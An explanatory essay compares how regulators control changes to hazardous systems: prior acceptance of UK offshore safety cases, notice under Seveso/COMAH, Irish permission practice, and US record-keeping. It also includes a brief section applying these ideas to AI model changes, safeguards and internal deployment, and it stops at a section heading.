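# Prior regulatory acceptance versus notification of changes to safety-critical systems

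## How regulators control changes: acceptance, notice and records

Firms keep changing the hazardous systems they run. For example, an oil company adds equipment to a platform, a drug maker alters a manufacturing step, or an AI developer retrains a model. In many industries, the law gives a regulator a role in the larger changes. Some regulators must agree before a change takes effect. Others are only notified, beforehand or afterwards, and some learn of the change only if they ask for the records. The *duty holder* is the firm legally responsible for the safety of the installation, product or model. A *material change* is one that affects risk enough to trigger a duty towards the regulator, and each regime sets that threshold differently.

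Suppose the reservoir under an offshore platform is losing pressure, and the operator wants to add a compressor to push the gas into the export pipeline. The regulator approved the platform years ago. Does the operator have to go back to the regulator about the compressor?

### Why one approval is not enough

Strictly speaking, the regulator approved the platform's *safety case* rather than the platform itself. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are under control. For a platform, it covers what could cause a major accident, how the company assesses and manages those hazards, and why no further precaution would be reasonably practicable.

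In the UK, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, assesses the safety case. According to HSE's guidance for its inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, acceptance means that an inspector, using professional judgement, found a reasoned case in the document. It "does not mean that the installation is safe". The duty holder has to show, but not prove, that its arrangements are adequate, and HSE does not verify the document's contents before accepting it.

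The acceptance is therefore only as reliable as the safety case, which describes the platform at a particular date. Once the compressor is running, parts of that description are no longer true. The platform holds more gas at high pressure and has new joints that can leak, but the fire and explosion calculations used the old quantities.

Much smaller changes can do the same. Suppose a fitter puts a temporary filter in the compressor's suction line, downstream of the sensor that shuts the compressor down when the incoming pressure drops. If the filter clogs, too little gas reaches the compressor, but the sensor still reads normal pressure and doesn't trip the shutdown, which the safety case still lists as working.

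HSE's test for a material change, as quoted in *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change* by the offshore trade body OEUK, is whether the change will probably alter the grounds on which HSE accepted the safety case. New ways of managing the platform can qualify, as can new hardware. For American chemical plants, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, also requires employers to update their hazard analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. This helps catch changes that were missed or have accumulated.

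### Five rungs, from strict to loose

Under *prior acceptance*, the strictest arrangement, a change may not take effect until the regulator has agreed to it. UK offshore law requires this for material changes, and a compressor that alters the fire and explosion calculations is very probably one. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), the operator must submit a revised safety case at least three months ahead, and the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The three-month period binds only the operator. In its guidance on the earlier 2005 rules, HSE said it aimed to finish within that time but was not legally obliged to. The operator could install the compressor in the meantime but could not run the platform with it in use until HSE accepted the revision.

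The next strictest control is *advance notice* with a waiting period. The operator decides on the change, describes it to the regulator, waits a set number of days and goes ahead unless the regulator objects. British operators drill wells on these terms, with 21 days' notice. A similar arrangement covers medicines in the United States, where eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sets out how a company may alter a drug after approval (an NDA is a new drug application). For a change with moderate potential to harm the product's quality, the company files its data with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start shipping 30 days after FDA receives them. If FDA replies within those 30 days that the change needs full approval or that information is missing, the company has to wait. If FDA does not reply, the company may ship while the review continues, but FDA can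 order it to stop if it disapproves the change. Under a rule like this, an operator would start up a compressor on about day 31, perhaps before the regulator had finished reviewing it.

With *plain advance notice*, there is no waiting period either. For example, under Article 11 (*Modification of an installation, an establishment or a storage facility*) of the EU's Seveso III directive on sites that hold dangerous substances, the operator updates its safety documents and informs the authority "in advance of that modification". The article sets no number of days and requires no reply. The authority's silence has no legal meaning, because the operator has not asked for anything. A regulator that objects to the compressor must act quickly, using its general powers to intervene.

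Under *notify-after*, the duty holder makes the change first, then reports it within a set time. US drug companies list their minor manufacturing changes in the next annual report to FDA, with the date of each and the data from any tests. The UK offshore rules also use notify-after for far more urgent cases. When an activity significantly raises the risk of a major accident, the duty holder must act to reduce the risk, if necessary by suspending the work, and tell the regulator no more than 24 hours later.

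The least strict arrangement is *keep-records*, in which the duty holder assesses and documents the change internally and shows the file on request. If the compressor had gone into an American chemical plant, the employer's written procedures would have had to cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, the time it needs and who within the company must authorise it. The company would also have trained the affected workers and carried out a safety review before start-up. A part that meets the old design specification, a "replacement in kind", is exempt from the procedure. All this may be as much work as revising a safety case, but no official reads the file before the change is made, and perhaps none ever does.

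### What silence means

Most of the reasons a regulator might not answer a request have nothing to do with the merits of the change, so legal systems need a rule for what silence means. ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, sorts these rules into a negative model, in which silence counts as refusal, and a positive model, in which a request counts as granted unless the authority refuses it in time. Most legal systems have both.

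Under the positive model, a change to a hazardous system may go ahead if the regulator has not objected by a deadline. This is called *deemed consent*, and the United States used to apply it to new chemicals. According to *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a company that gave notice of a new chemical could once start making it when the review period ran out, unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk. Since amendments in 2016, EPA must reach a determination on every notice before the chemical can go to market, even if the review period has run out.

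By that definition, the UK rule for wells is also deemed consent, but the regulator rejects the term. Until the end of June 1996, an operator needed written consent to drill, complete or abandon a well, and applied 28 days ahead. Notice replaced consent on 1 July 1996. In its 2021 guidance, *Understanding offshore oil and gas wells notifications*, the Offshore Major Accident Regulator was still correcting operators who submitted a notice and then asked when they would receive approval, which it does not give. An operator may legally start when the notice period ends, but if the regulator has taken no action, that "is not implied consent", and the operator should not start unless the work is safe.

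Whether a rule requires consent or only notice does not affect timing, but it matters a good deal after an accident, when an operator with consent can point to the official who signed it. Under the notice rule, the operator, its contractors and an independent well examiner appointed by the operator make the decision without the regulator.

The stricter arrangement can also be faster. Under the old consent rule, an operator could start as soon as it received the consent letter, even on day five. Under the notice rule, it must wait the full 10 or 21 days unless the regulator formally agrees to a shorter period.

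### Two ways to be wrong

A system for regulating changes can let a dangerous change through or delay a safe one. Requirements for acceptance, notice or records each carry both risks, in different proportions.

Requiring prior acceptance tends to cause delay. OECD analysts, writing about licences and permits in general, call approval before an activity begins a "go or don't go" process. They recommend using it with caution and restraint, because blocking risks at the outset can also do significant economic and social damage. In safety regulation, delay can also lead to an accident, for example if a leaking compressor stays in service while its replacement awaits acceptance. Several of the strict regimes allow for this. A US drug company may strengthen a warning on most parts of a label as soon as FDA receives the filing, without the 30-day wait, and it can request a faster review of a major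 change on public health grounds. UK offshore law requires the duty holder to follow its accepted safety case, but the duty holder has a defence in court if following it would have been bad for people's safety and there was no time to revise it.

The less strict controls, which are plain notice, notify-after and keep-records, involve almost no waiting for the firm, but they all rely on it to recognise a dangerous change when it proposes one. They differ in how soon the regulator can find out that the firm got it wrong. With notice, an inspector at least knows that the compressor exists, whereas with records alone, the regulator may first learn of it from a routine inspection or a fire.

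A waiting period falls between prior acceptance and simple notification, and how well it works depends heavily on staffing. It caps the delay at a fixed number of days whatever the workload, but if too few inspectors face too many notices, the notices go through with less scrutiny or none. In its framework for handling well notices, HSE wants its specialists to confer with their environmental counterparts before they query an operator, if both are available, and adds that "unavailability of inspectors should not slow down the process". Under prior acceptance, the same shortage produces a queue. An overstretched regulator makes mistakes under either rule, and the kind of mistake depends largely on whether its silence allows or blocks a change.

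Even when a change needs prior acceptance, an inspector who judges the firm's document without verifying it can accept a bad change that is described well.

### How an AI model changes

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A developer can train a new model, which produces new weights, or train an existing one further, which changes its weights. It can also leave the weights alone and change the safeguards around them, such as the filters that intercept dangerous requests or the rules on who gets access. Changes to safeguards can matter as much as changes to weights. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 sends certain requests about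 cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted. A regulator who looked only for new weights would miss the difference between them. Anthropic had set the safeguards cautiously, so they caught some harmless requests, and it was working to reduce these false alarms as fast as it could. Each such adjustment changes a safety system in a product already on sale. Fable 5.1 came out less than three months after Fable 5, with new safeguards for business customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

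When a change "takes effect" is also less obvious for a model than for a compressor, which has a start-up date. A *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models (each law sets its own threshold), usually goes into use in stages. *Internal deployment*, the developer's use of the model inside the company, comes before any release and may last weeks or months. Anthropic had an earlier model, Mythos Preview, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that release itself can be gradual, limited to approved users, or confined to the developer's own servers.

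During those weeks, staff use the model as well as test it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes how developers increasingly rely on such models for their own engineering and AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists what sets this use apart: the model may run in a different configuration from the public version, with privileged access to company systems, on high-stakes work and out of public view. A model that can modify code and launch training runs may also affect later models. A rule that requires acceptance before release would not cover any of this internal use.

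### Three positions

There are three broad positions on how the law should treat changes. *Accept first* makes the regulator's agreement a condition of any material change, as UK offshore safety cases do. *Notify or record* leaves the decision with the firm and gives the regulator information, as at Seveso sites, or access to the files, as at American chemical plants. *Sort by risk* assigns each change to a category according to the harm it could do. The EMA's *New variations guidelines to streamline lifecycle management of medicines* (2025) describes the European system for medicines, which runs from Type IA changes with minimal impact, such as a new company address, to Type II changes, such as a new medical use.

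Real regimes mix acceptance and notification. The UK offshore rules require acceptance for a material change to the platform, but they never count a well operation as a material change to the safety case. An operator can therefore drill after giving 21 days' notice, even though the regulations list loss of well control as a major accident.

The firm usually makes the first decision about which level of control a change needs. This is *self-screening*: the duty holder applies the legal criteria to its own change to determine whether it needs approval. OEUK concedes that the decision "can be challenging" for its industry. Its guide offers worked examples, each with a default answer to whether the change is material: yes, likely, possible, unlikely or no.

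## The case for acceptance before the change: UK offshore safety cases

Britain adopted prior acceptance offshore because of the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and a series of fires destroyed the North Sea oil platform, run by Occidental, and killed 167 men. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen reported in 1990 with 106 recommendations. The most important was that every operator should have to submit a safety case to the regulator.

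### What Cullen found

In a Commons debate that December, an MP summarised Cullen's view that gas leaked because the night staff tried to restart a pump without knowing that someone had removed a safety valve (Hansard, the official report of Parliament, 1990). Platforms have a *permit-to-work* system, a set of written permits and handovers between shifts, to prevent this kind of mistake. When the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, presented the report to MPs on 12 November, he said Occidental's system had also broken down in an earlier accident, for which the company was prosecuted and fined (Hansard, 1990).

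Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies. But Cullen concluded that senior managers were "too easily satisfied" about safety, and that the inspection system put too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed it. A visiting inspector can spot a corroded valve much more easily than a careless handover between shifts.

Cullen therefore wanted each operator to assess its own installation formally and present the results in a safety case. The case would cover the company's management of safety, its control of major hazards, and the arrangements for refuge, escape and rescue. No new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case, and operators of existing installations should submit theirs as soon as practicable. The company would then audit itself, and the regulator would check the audits. Cullen described the safety case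 as primarily a way for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe. On that view, the regulator's acceptance is a check on the company's own work.

A rule about material changes would probably not have prevented the disaster. Restarting a pump is routine work that nobody would submit to a regulator for approval in advance. Acceptance might have helped at an earlier stage, because someone outside Occidental would have had to judge whether its permit system was adequate.

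The first safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE. *U.K. offshore safety regime raises new challenges*, an article from HSE's offshore division, reports that operators finished putting them into practice in November 1995. The current version dates from 2015.

### Regulation 24, step by step

Regulation 24 of the 2015 Regulations begins by requiring the duty holder to revise the safety case whenever "appropriate", and a material change to the installation always makes revision appropriate. An operator therefore cannot install a compressor and leave the safety case as it was.

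A revision that makes a material change to the safety case is "not effective" until the duty holder has sent the regulator a version showing clearly where the proposed revisions go, and the regulator has accepted them. The duty holder must normally send this version at least three months before making the revisions, or six weeks before for a combined operation, in which two installations work together, such as a drilling rig alongside a platform. The regulator may shorten either period.

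A "competent authority" makes the decision. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* define this as HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly. In practice, HSE works in partnership with the government's offshore environmental regulator as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

Under Regulation 24, moving a production installation to operate it elsewhere, or converting one to a non-production use, is always a material change. Drilling needs only notice because a well operation never counts as a material change.

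Regulation 25 gives the regulator a separate power to direct a duty holder to revise its safety case. The conditions in regulation 24 apply only to revisions the duty holder makes because they are appropriate, not to those the regulator directs.

All other revisions take effect without acceptance. By definition, they become part of the "current safety case" alongside the text the regulator accepted. After years of small updates, a platform's safety case may contain a good deal that the regulator has never accepted.

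### Which changes are material

Regulation 24 does not define "material", so operators rely on HSE's test of whether a change alters the grounds for the original acceptance. According to HSE's official guidance (L154), as quoted by OEUK, those grounds alter when the operator has to change the basis of its decisions about controlling risk or review whether its controls on major hazards are still adequate.

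The compressor is a material change. Suppose the operator designed the platform's blast walls for a certain quantity of gas at a certain pressure. The compressor raises both, so an engineer has to work out whether the walls would still withstand an explosion. The need for that review makes the change material, even if the walls turn out to be strong enough.

Now suppose seawater has corroded a length of the pipe that feeds the platform's fire-water sprays. The operator replaces it with pipe of the same bore and pressure rating, made from a more corrosion-resistant alloy. The sprays deliver the same amount of water to the same places, so the fire calculations still hold and nobody has to reconsider the controls. The operator corrects the description of the pipe in the safety case, and the revision takes effect without the regulator's acceptance.

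The way the operator does the work could change that answer. If it has to shut off the sprays in one part of the platform for six weeks while production continues, the platform is running without a control that the safety case relies on. That could well be material, even though the new pipe does exactly what the old one did.

For each of its examples, OEUK's guide gives the factors that make the change more or less likely to be material. It covers only production installations and encourages operators to consult HSE while deciding. Management changes can also be material, so an operator that moved its control room ashore would probably need acceptance even if it changed no hazardous equipment.

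### Ninety days of assessment

The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives the timetable for a material change. The regulator assigns its staff on day 1. They complete an initial review by day 15 and send back any submission that has little prospect of acceptance. They also write instructions on what each specialist should assess. The specialists read the case between days 16 and 40 and raise formal "assessment issues", which the operator has until day 59 to answer. If the answers are late or inadequate, the regulator may ask the operator to agree to a later decision date. The specialists finish by day 80, their manager recommends a decision by day 85, and another official makes the decision by day 90. The timetable for a new production platform is 180 days.

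Two rules in that timetable limit what the system can do. First, specialists must keep to their instructions and do not have to reassess anything the regulator accepted earlier. This saves a lot of work, but they could miss a problem between the new equipment and the old. A new compressor might endanger an escape route that the regulator accepted ten years ago, and nobody would check the route unless the instructions mentioned it. Second, an operator cannot have two safety cases for the same installation under assessment at once. If each assessment takes the full 90 days, a platform can have about four rounds of material changes a year, although an operator could presumably put several changes into one submission.

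HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, sets out what assessors look for. The operator should have used a systematic method to identify every reasonably foreseeable major accident hazard. It should have evaluated the risks, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, and considered a range of further precautions. It has to judge whether each precaution is reasonably practicable, and describe its emergency arrangements and how it consulted the workforce's safety representatives.

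Assessors also examine the company's management. A safety case is unlikely to be accepted unless it describes the company's permit-to-work system (the kind of system that failed on Piper Alpha) and its procedure for controlling changes. The regulator never sees most small changes, but it has some influence over them because it has accepted the procedure that the company uses to screen them.

Under HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2024), the duty holder pays for all the time inspectors spend on its case, including planning, record-keeping and correspondence. It also pays for HSE to consider a request to shorten the three months. HSE (2026) raised the offshore rate from £322 to £332 an hour on 1 April 2026.

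Assessors spend most of those hours reading. HSE's charging guide describes visits to an installation as a rare part of assessment. But Peter Wilkinson, then an offshore safety official in the Australian government, wrote in *Safety Cases* (2002) that a great deal of checking took place before acceptance when an installation was new or the change was substantial. Practice may have changed since then, or the difference may be in the labels, because HSE classes a visit to compare the safety case with actual conditions as inspection, which can happen at the same time as assessment.

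Acceptance, which HSE calls "giving a permission", binds the operator but is not an assurance that the platform is safe. Wilkinson explained that once the regulator accepts the description of how the company will run the installation, running it any other way is an offence. The company in effect writes detailed rules for itself, which the regulator can then enforce.

### The firm's interest in going ahead

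The general argument for prior acceptance starts with the company's financial incentives. By the time it proposes a change, it has usually spent money on the design and expects to earn more from the result. Those earnings are near and fairly certain, whereas the accident may never happen. *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, an article in The Independent by a University of Glasgow professor, gives an example: operators soon began to challenge some of Cullen's key recommendations after the disaster, in particular a temporary safe refuge on every installation, which would be expensive.

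One objection is that the firm also has the most to lose. Occidental lost an entire platform. Wilkinson accepts that an operator knows its installation better than any inspector can, so one might expect the operator to be the best judge of a change.

Cullen's finding that Occidental's managers were too easily satisfied partly answers this. Fear of an accident does little to motivate people who sincerely believe that their precautions work, and a prosecution had not been enough to fix the permit system. A company that needs acceptance has to persuade someone who does not share its confidence and who gains nothing if the change goes ahead.

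That last condition is not met automatically. Before the inquiry, the Department of Energy was responsible for offshore safety. Wakeham told MPs that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production ahead of safety. Cullen still recommended, on balance, moving that responsibility to HSE.

### What an outsider notices

The argument also depends on an outside reviewer noticing things the firm has missed. At an anniversary conference in Aberdeen, Lord Cullen said he was struck by how often warning signs had come before major accidents. People inside a company can get used to signs that a newcomer may still find alarming.

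Wilkinson described an offshore gas platform where the main export pipeline ran along a corridor next to the living quarters. A quantitative risk assessment, which multiplies the likelihood of each kind of failure by its consequences, indicated that the risk did not justify any modifications, but good engineering practice suggested otherwise. The blast walls and the pipeline's supports were strengthened, and an automatic system was added to release the gas pressure in an emergency. The calculation needed challenging, but Wilkinson did not record whether the challenge came from HSE or from the operator's own engineers.

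In another of Wilkinson's examples, the operator clearly found the problem itself. It had modified a 1970s platform to receive a pipeline from another field. While preparing its safety case, it realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent about £6 million fixing this. He believed most of the benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it.

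If the benefit comes from the preparation, the case for acceptance is weaker, because a regulator could require the same analysis, let the company keep it on file, and avoid the three-month wait. But Wilkinson argued that companies prepare more carefully when they expect a competent reader who can reject their work, and he had some evidence that operators act in anticipation. One operator, expecting the safety case regulations, built new living quarters on a separate structure 70 metres from the main platform. However, that operator expected both to have to write a safety case and to need it accepted, so the example cannot show which requirement prompted the change.

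### When the safety case becomes paperwork

Critics also object that safety cases turn into paperwork. Wilkinson, who broadly favoured them, conceded much of this. HSE's inspectors at first pressed for much detail, because vague promises are hard to assess and harder to enforce. The documents grew, and companies wrote them more to win acceptance than to help their own staff. At some older nuclear installations, a safety case could consist of thousands of separate documents.

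Risk calculations had a similar problem. Engineers had plenty of data on how often ordinary valves fail, but it was unclear whether the data applied to the very large, individually made shutdown valves on platforms. HSE partly responded. Since 2005 the regulations have not specifically required quantitative risk assessment, and HSE now asks operators, in APOSC, to judge which methods suit the risk.

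The best-known safety case failure involved a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The Royal Air Force's safety case for the Nimrod had failed to identify the hazards that led to the crash. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Hopkins, 2012, *Explaining "Safety Case"*).

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian academic who studies industrial disasters, uses the crash to argue that an outside regulator should test and accept safety cases. Nobody had presented the Nimrod safety case to an external regulator. The organisation approved it internally, without scrutiny, at a "customer acceptance conference", so its many errors went unnoticed.

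The reply is fair, but the crash shows only that a bad safety case can survive when no outsider challenges it. It does not show that a regulator would have found the errors. Hopkins himself argues that safety case regimes have worked well only where the regulator was competent, independent and well resourced. He adds that assessing a safety case takes a high level of expertise, and that without it acceptance degenerates into a rubber stamp.

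A good description can mislead even an expert reader. Wilkinson had come across well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose safety cases made them look better than they were. Prior acceptance therefore does not replace inspection. Hopkins wants inspectors to visit and check that each control in the safety case works as the company intended. Prior acceptance on these terms is expensive, because inspectors would have to be able to talk to company risk managers as equals, and regulators would have to pay them much more than they usually do.

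### Stopping a change or undoing it

The argument also depends on the claim that stopping a bad change costs less than undoing it. On the gas platform with the pipeline beside the living quarters, for example, the safest remedies would have been to move the pipeline's riser, the section that connects it to the platform, or to put the living quarters on another structure. By then, neither was considered reasonably practicable, so the remedy was stronger walls and supports.

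A regulator that waits until equipment is in place can end up able to require less, because the cost of a precaution affects whether British law demands it. The law requires a company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. According to Hopkins, the leading interpretation is that the company must take an effective precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Before construction, moving a pipeline may mean little more than redrawing a plan, but afterwards it may mean months of lost production, and the law may no longer require it.

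Hopkins gives an American example of how hard it can be to demand improvements later. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US workplace safety regulator wanted the refinery's existing relief valves to meet an industry performance standard. BP agreed to apply the standard only to new installations and contested the fines. The dispute was partly about the wording of American rules, which Hopkins contrasts with the broader British duty, but it also shows that a company will accept a standard much more readily for equipment it has not yet installed.

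Many changes are easy to reverse. An operator can restore an old procedure in a day, and if the new one is unlikely to do serious harm in the meantime, there is little reason to make it wait three months. The argument for prior acceptance applies to changes that are hard to undo, or that could kill people before anyone can undo them. In 1974, after a badly executed modification at a chemical plant at Flixborough in England, several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people.

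The offshore rules do not fully follow this logic either. A review would save most at the design stage, before construction starts. Yet the 2005 regulations replaced the *design safety case* with an earlier notification, which HSE may comment on but does not accept or reject. Formal acceptance comes later, when the operator may already have paid for the equipment. Refusing at that point means asking the company to write off a large investment, which probably influences some decisions. HSE responds by encouraging operators to discuss the main safety issues with it before they submit anything.

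### Who answers for an accepted change

Some regulators worry that acceptance makes companies less careful. In 2012 James Watson, the director of the American offshore safety regulator, defended its plan to carry out very few audits itself. Hopkins quotes him as saying that if the industry relied on the government, "they're not going to be engaged in this thing". Watson was talking about audits, but the worry applies at least as much to acceptance, because a manager with a letter from the regulator may feel that someone else has checked the change.

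An operator's legal duty to reduce risk continues after the regulator accepts its safety case. Wakeham told MPs that the primary responsibility for safety "will always remain" with the operator. Hopkins points out that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it carried out a hazard identification process if that process missed hazards a reasonable operator would have found. He considers it relatively easy to prosecute an operator under this duty after a major accident.

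That addresses the legal question, but not how carefully managers behave once they have the acceptance letter. Occidental's managers were complacent before Britain had offshore safety cases, so acceptance is not the only thing that makes companies relax. But government inspectors had visited them regularly, which may have reassured them in much the same way.

If a platform explodes after HSE has accepted its safety case, the public may well blame HSE. Wilkinson thought this would be fair only if an accepted control plainly could not have worked. He considered that unlikely because, in his experience, accidents usually happen when operators fall short of their own standards, though he gave no figures. The prospect of blame could make assessors more thorough, but it could also lead them to ask for more detail than they need. Early safety cases were already too long for the people who worked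 on the platforms.

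## The case for notice or records: Seveso sites and US chemical plants

British offshore operators wait for HSE's acceptance before making a material change. Operators of refineries and chemical works on land mostly do not, although an accident there can also kill dozens of people, and people often live just outside the site. European law generally requires these operators to tell the regulator before a significant change, while American law mostly requires them to keep records of it.

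### What Article 11 requires

The EU's Seveso III directive sorts sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Upper-tier operators must send the authority a safety report, the onshore counterpart of a safety case. Article 11, *Modification of an installation, an establishment or a storage facility*, requires advance notice of any modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards or could move the site from one tier to the other.

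Nothing in Article 11 makes the operator wait for an answer from the authority, so it is not an approval rule, even though the authority receives much the same kind of information as HSE does under regulation 24 offshore.

The authority can still stop a change that it considers dangerous. Under Article 19 of *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), member states must prohibit the use of an installation if the operator's precautions are "seriously deficient", and may prohibit it if the operator has not sent the required information on time. Offshore, an operator whose safety case is vague does not get it accepted. At a Seveso site, the burden of argument shifts to the authority. Once it has received all the paperwork, it must find something seriously wrong with the precautions themselves to stop a change, and may then have to defend that finding if the operator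 appeals.

Planning law can also require approval. Article 13 of *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires member states to control significant modifications through their land-use policies, and Article 15 gives the public an early chance to comment on modifications subject to those controls. Whether an operator needs permission therefore depends on the country.

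### Britain: notice, with one exception

Britain applies the directive's safety rules through *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, usually called COMAH. An operator must notify the authority before making a significant change to the quantity or nature of its dangerous substances or to the processes that use them, or any other modification that could have significant consequences for major accident hazards. At an upper-tier site, the operator must also send the authority any revised parts of the safety report before making the modification.

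The regulations do not specify how far in advance an operator must give notice of a change, so it could apparently email the notice one day and start work the next. HSE's *COMAH Notifications* tells operators to get in touch if they have had no acknowledgement within 10 days, but an acknowledgement only confirms that the notice arrived.

The rules are looser for changes to how a company manages safety. The operator reviews its safety report after such a change and sends any revision "without delay", so it gives notice only after the change. This is hard to reconcile with Piper Alpha, where the permit-to-work system, a part of safety management, failed.

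The exception concerns sites that change tier. Suppose the operator of a lower-tier warehouse wants to store enough extra solvent to reach the upper tier. COMAH then treats the warehouse as a new establishment, so the operator must send the authority a safety report and wait for its conclusions before making the change. HSE advises such operators to notify it three to four months before they start. Read literally, the rule might also cover inventory changes at any upper-tier site built since June 2015.

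This comes close to prior acceptance, because the operator cannot proceed until the authority replies. The regulations do not require favourable conclusions, but an operator would be rash to ignore unfavourable ones. Under regulation 23 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the authority must prohibit operation if it finds the precautions seriously deficient, and it must take into account any serious failure to act on earlier inspection findings.

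COMAH also does not implement the directive's articles on land-use planning, according to the explanatory note to *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*. Under separate legislation, a site needs hazardous substances consent, usually from the local planning authority, before it holds more than a set quantity of a listed substance. An operator that wanted to store much more chlorine might therefore only have to notify HSE but still need the planning authority's consent.

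### Ireland: notice that works like permission

Ireland's regulations follow Article 11 closely but add that the operator must inform the Health and Safety Authority (HSA) early enough for it to review the change. The HSA then decides whether the operator should take additional technical measures, such as an extra automatic shutdown. If the HSA tells the operator not to proceed without them, the operator must comply. If the HSA refers the change to the planning authority, the operator must wait for the outcome.

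HSA's *Guidance on ‘Significant Modifications’ Under the COMAH Regulations* (2023) states that the operator may proceed with any other significant modification only if HSA has given "formal permission", although the regulations do not say this. In practice, Ireland therefore has something very like prior acceptance, based on an article that requires only notice.

The operator first screens the change itself, checking whether an accident could now reach further, harm more people or become more likely to harm them. It ignores any new safeguards it plans to add. For a toxic release, "reach" means the distance at which one exposed person in a hundred would die. If none of these risks has increased, the operator records the change in a log and keeps the screening results for three years in case an inspector asks for them. Adding a pump to an area that already has several would probably only need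 to be logged.

Otherwise the operator calculates the yearly risk of death after the change, and HSA's response depends on the result.

| Yearly risk of death after the change | People on the site | People outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | HSA permits the change | HSA permits the change |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | HSA permits it if no further precaution is reasonably practicable | HSA refers it to the planning authority unless the operator can bring the risk below 1 in a million |
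| Above 1 in 10,000 | HSA rejects it unless it reduces an existing risk | As above |

In one of HSA's invented examples, an operator wants to switch a storage tank from one toxic liquid to another. The chance of a major leak stays at about 1.1 in 10,000 a year, but ten metres from the tank's containment wall, the new liquid's vapour would kill 8.5% of people exposed, compared with 3% for the old one. Multiplying the leak frequency by the death rate gives a yearly risk of death of 9.35 in a million at that spot, up from 3.3. Nobody is there more than a quarter of the time, so the risk to a worker is about 2.3 in a million. HSA would permit the change if the operator showed that it had taken every reasonable precaution.

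If the same tank, holding the same liquid, stood beside the site boundary, the relevant figure would be 9.35 in a million, because the off-site limit applies to the place whether or not anyone is there. That exceeds even the looser limit of 5 in a million for industrial neighbours. If the operator could not reduce the risk, the planning authority would also have to consider the change.

HSA aims to reply within four weeks of receiving the right documents, and charges between €1,800 and €6,000. The UK offshore timetable allows 90 days. So a regulator can review significant changes fairly quickly, at least when the documents are complete and the operator calculates the risk by the regulator's prescribed method.

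### The American file

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, introduced its rule for hazardous chemical processes in 1992. *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) is intended to protect employees from the consequences of chemical accidents. The rule covers listed chemicals above threshold quantities, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid in one place.

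Suppose a plant replaces a worn pump with one that delivers higher pressure. This is not a replacement in kind, so the employer must follow its written change procedure before installing the new pump. For this pump, that would include checking whether the downstream pipes and relief valves can take the extra pressure.

If the change alters the plant's recorded safety information, such as the design basis for its relief valves, the employer must update those records. The safety review before start-up must then confirm, among other things, that the new equipment matches its specification and that adequate emergency procedures are in place.

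OSHA takes no part in this process. The management-of-change paragraph, as eCFR publishes it, does not require employers to file anything, and it sets no waiting period or threshold of seriousness. Workers are the people most likely to check the records, because the employer must give them and their representatives access to the hazard analyses and the other information the rule requires.

The American procedure has the advantage of applying to changes of any size. It covers every change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures other than a replacement in kind, whereas a UK offshore operator needs acceptance only for material changes and HSA reviews only significant ones. US law therefore requires an analysis of thousands of small changes that a European regulator would never see. However, the American list does not include staffing or management structure, while COMAH covers changes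 to the whole safety management system.

EPA, the environmental regulator, has an overlapping rule aimed at accidents that could harm people or the environment beyond the plant. Its change procedure, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Management of change*, is almost word for word the same as OSHA's. But EPA also requires the company to file a risk management plan with the agency and keep it up to date.

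Most of those updates can follow the change. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 40. Protection of Environment § 40.68.190 Updates*, current as of January 2025, the company has six months to update its plan after a change that requires a new hazard analysis. EPA's *After a reportable accident, do I have to revise my RMP?* sets the same six-month deadline for adding a new accident to the company's record. But when the company brings a regulated substance into a new process above the threshold quantity, EPA must have the updated plan by the day the substance arrives.

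Under the distance test in CustomsMobile's *Review and update*, a company must redo its off-site analysis within six months if a change could be expected to alter the distance an accident could reach by a factor of two or more. Suppose a toxic cloud could travel one kilometre, and a larger tank would let it travel 1.9 kilometres. The area at risk would be about 3.6 times as large, but this test would not require a new analysis before the next five-yearly one. The company would have to tell EPA sooner only if the larger tank met one of the other tests.

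### Why leave the decision with the operator?

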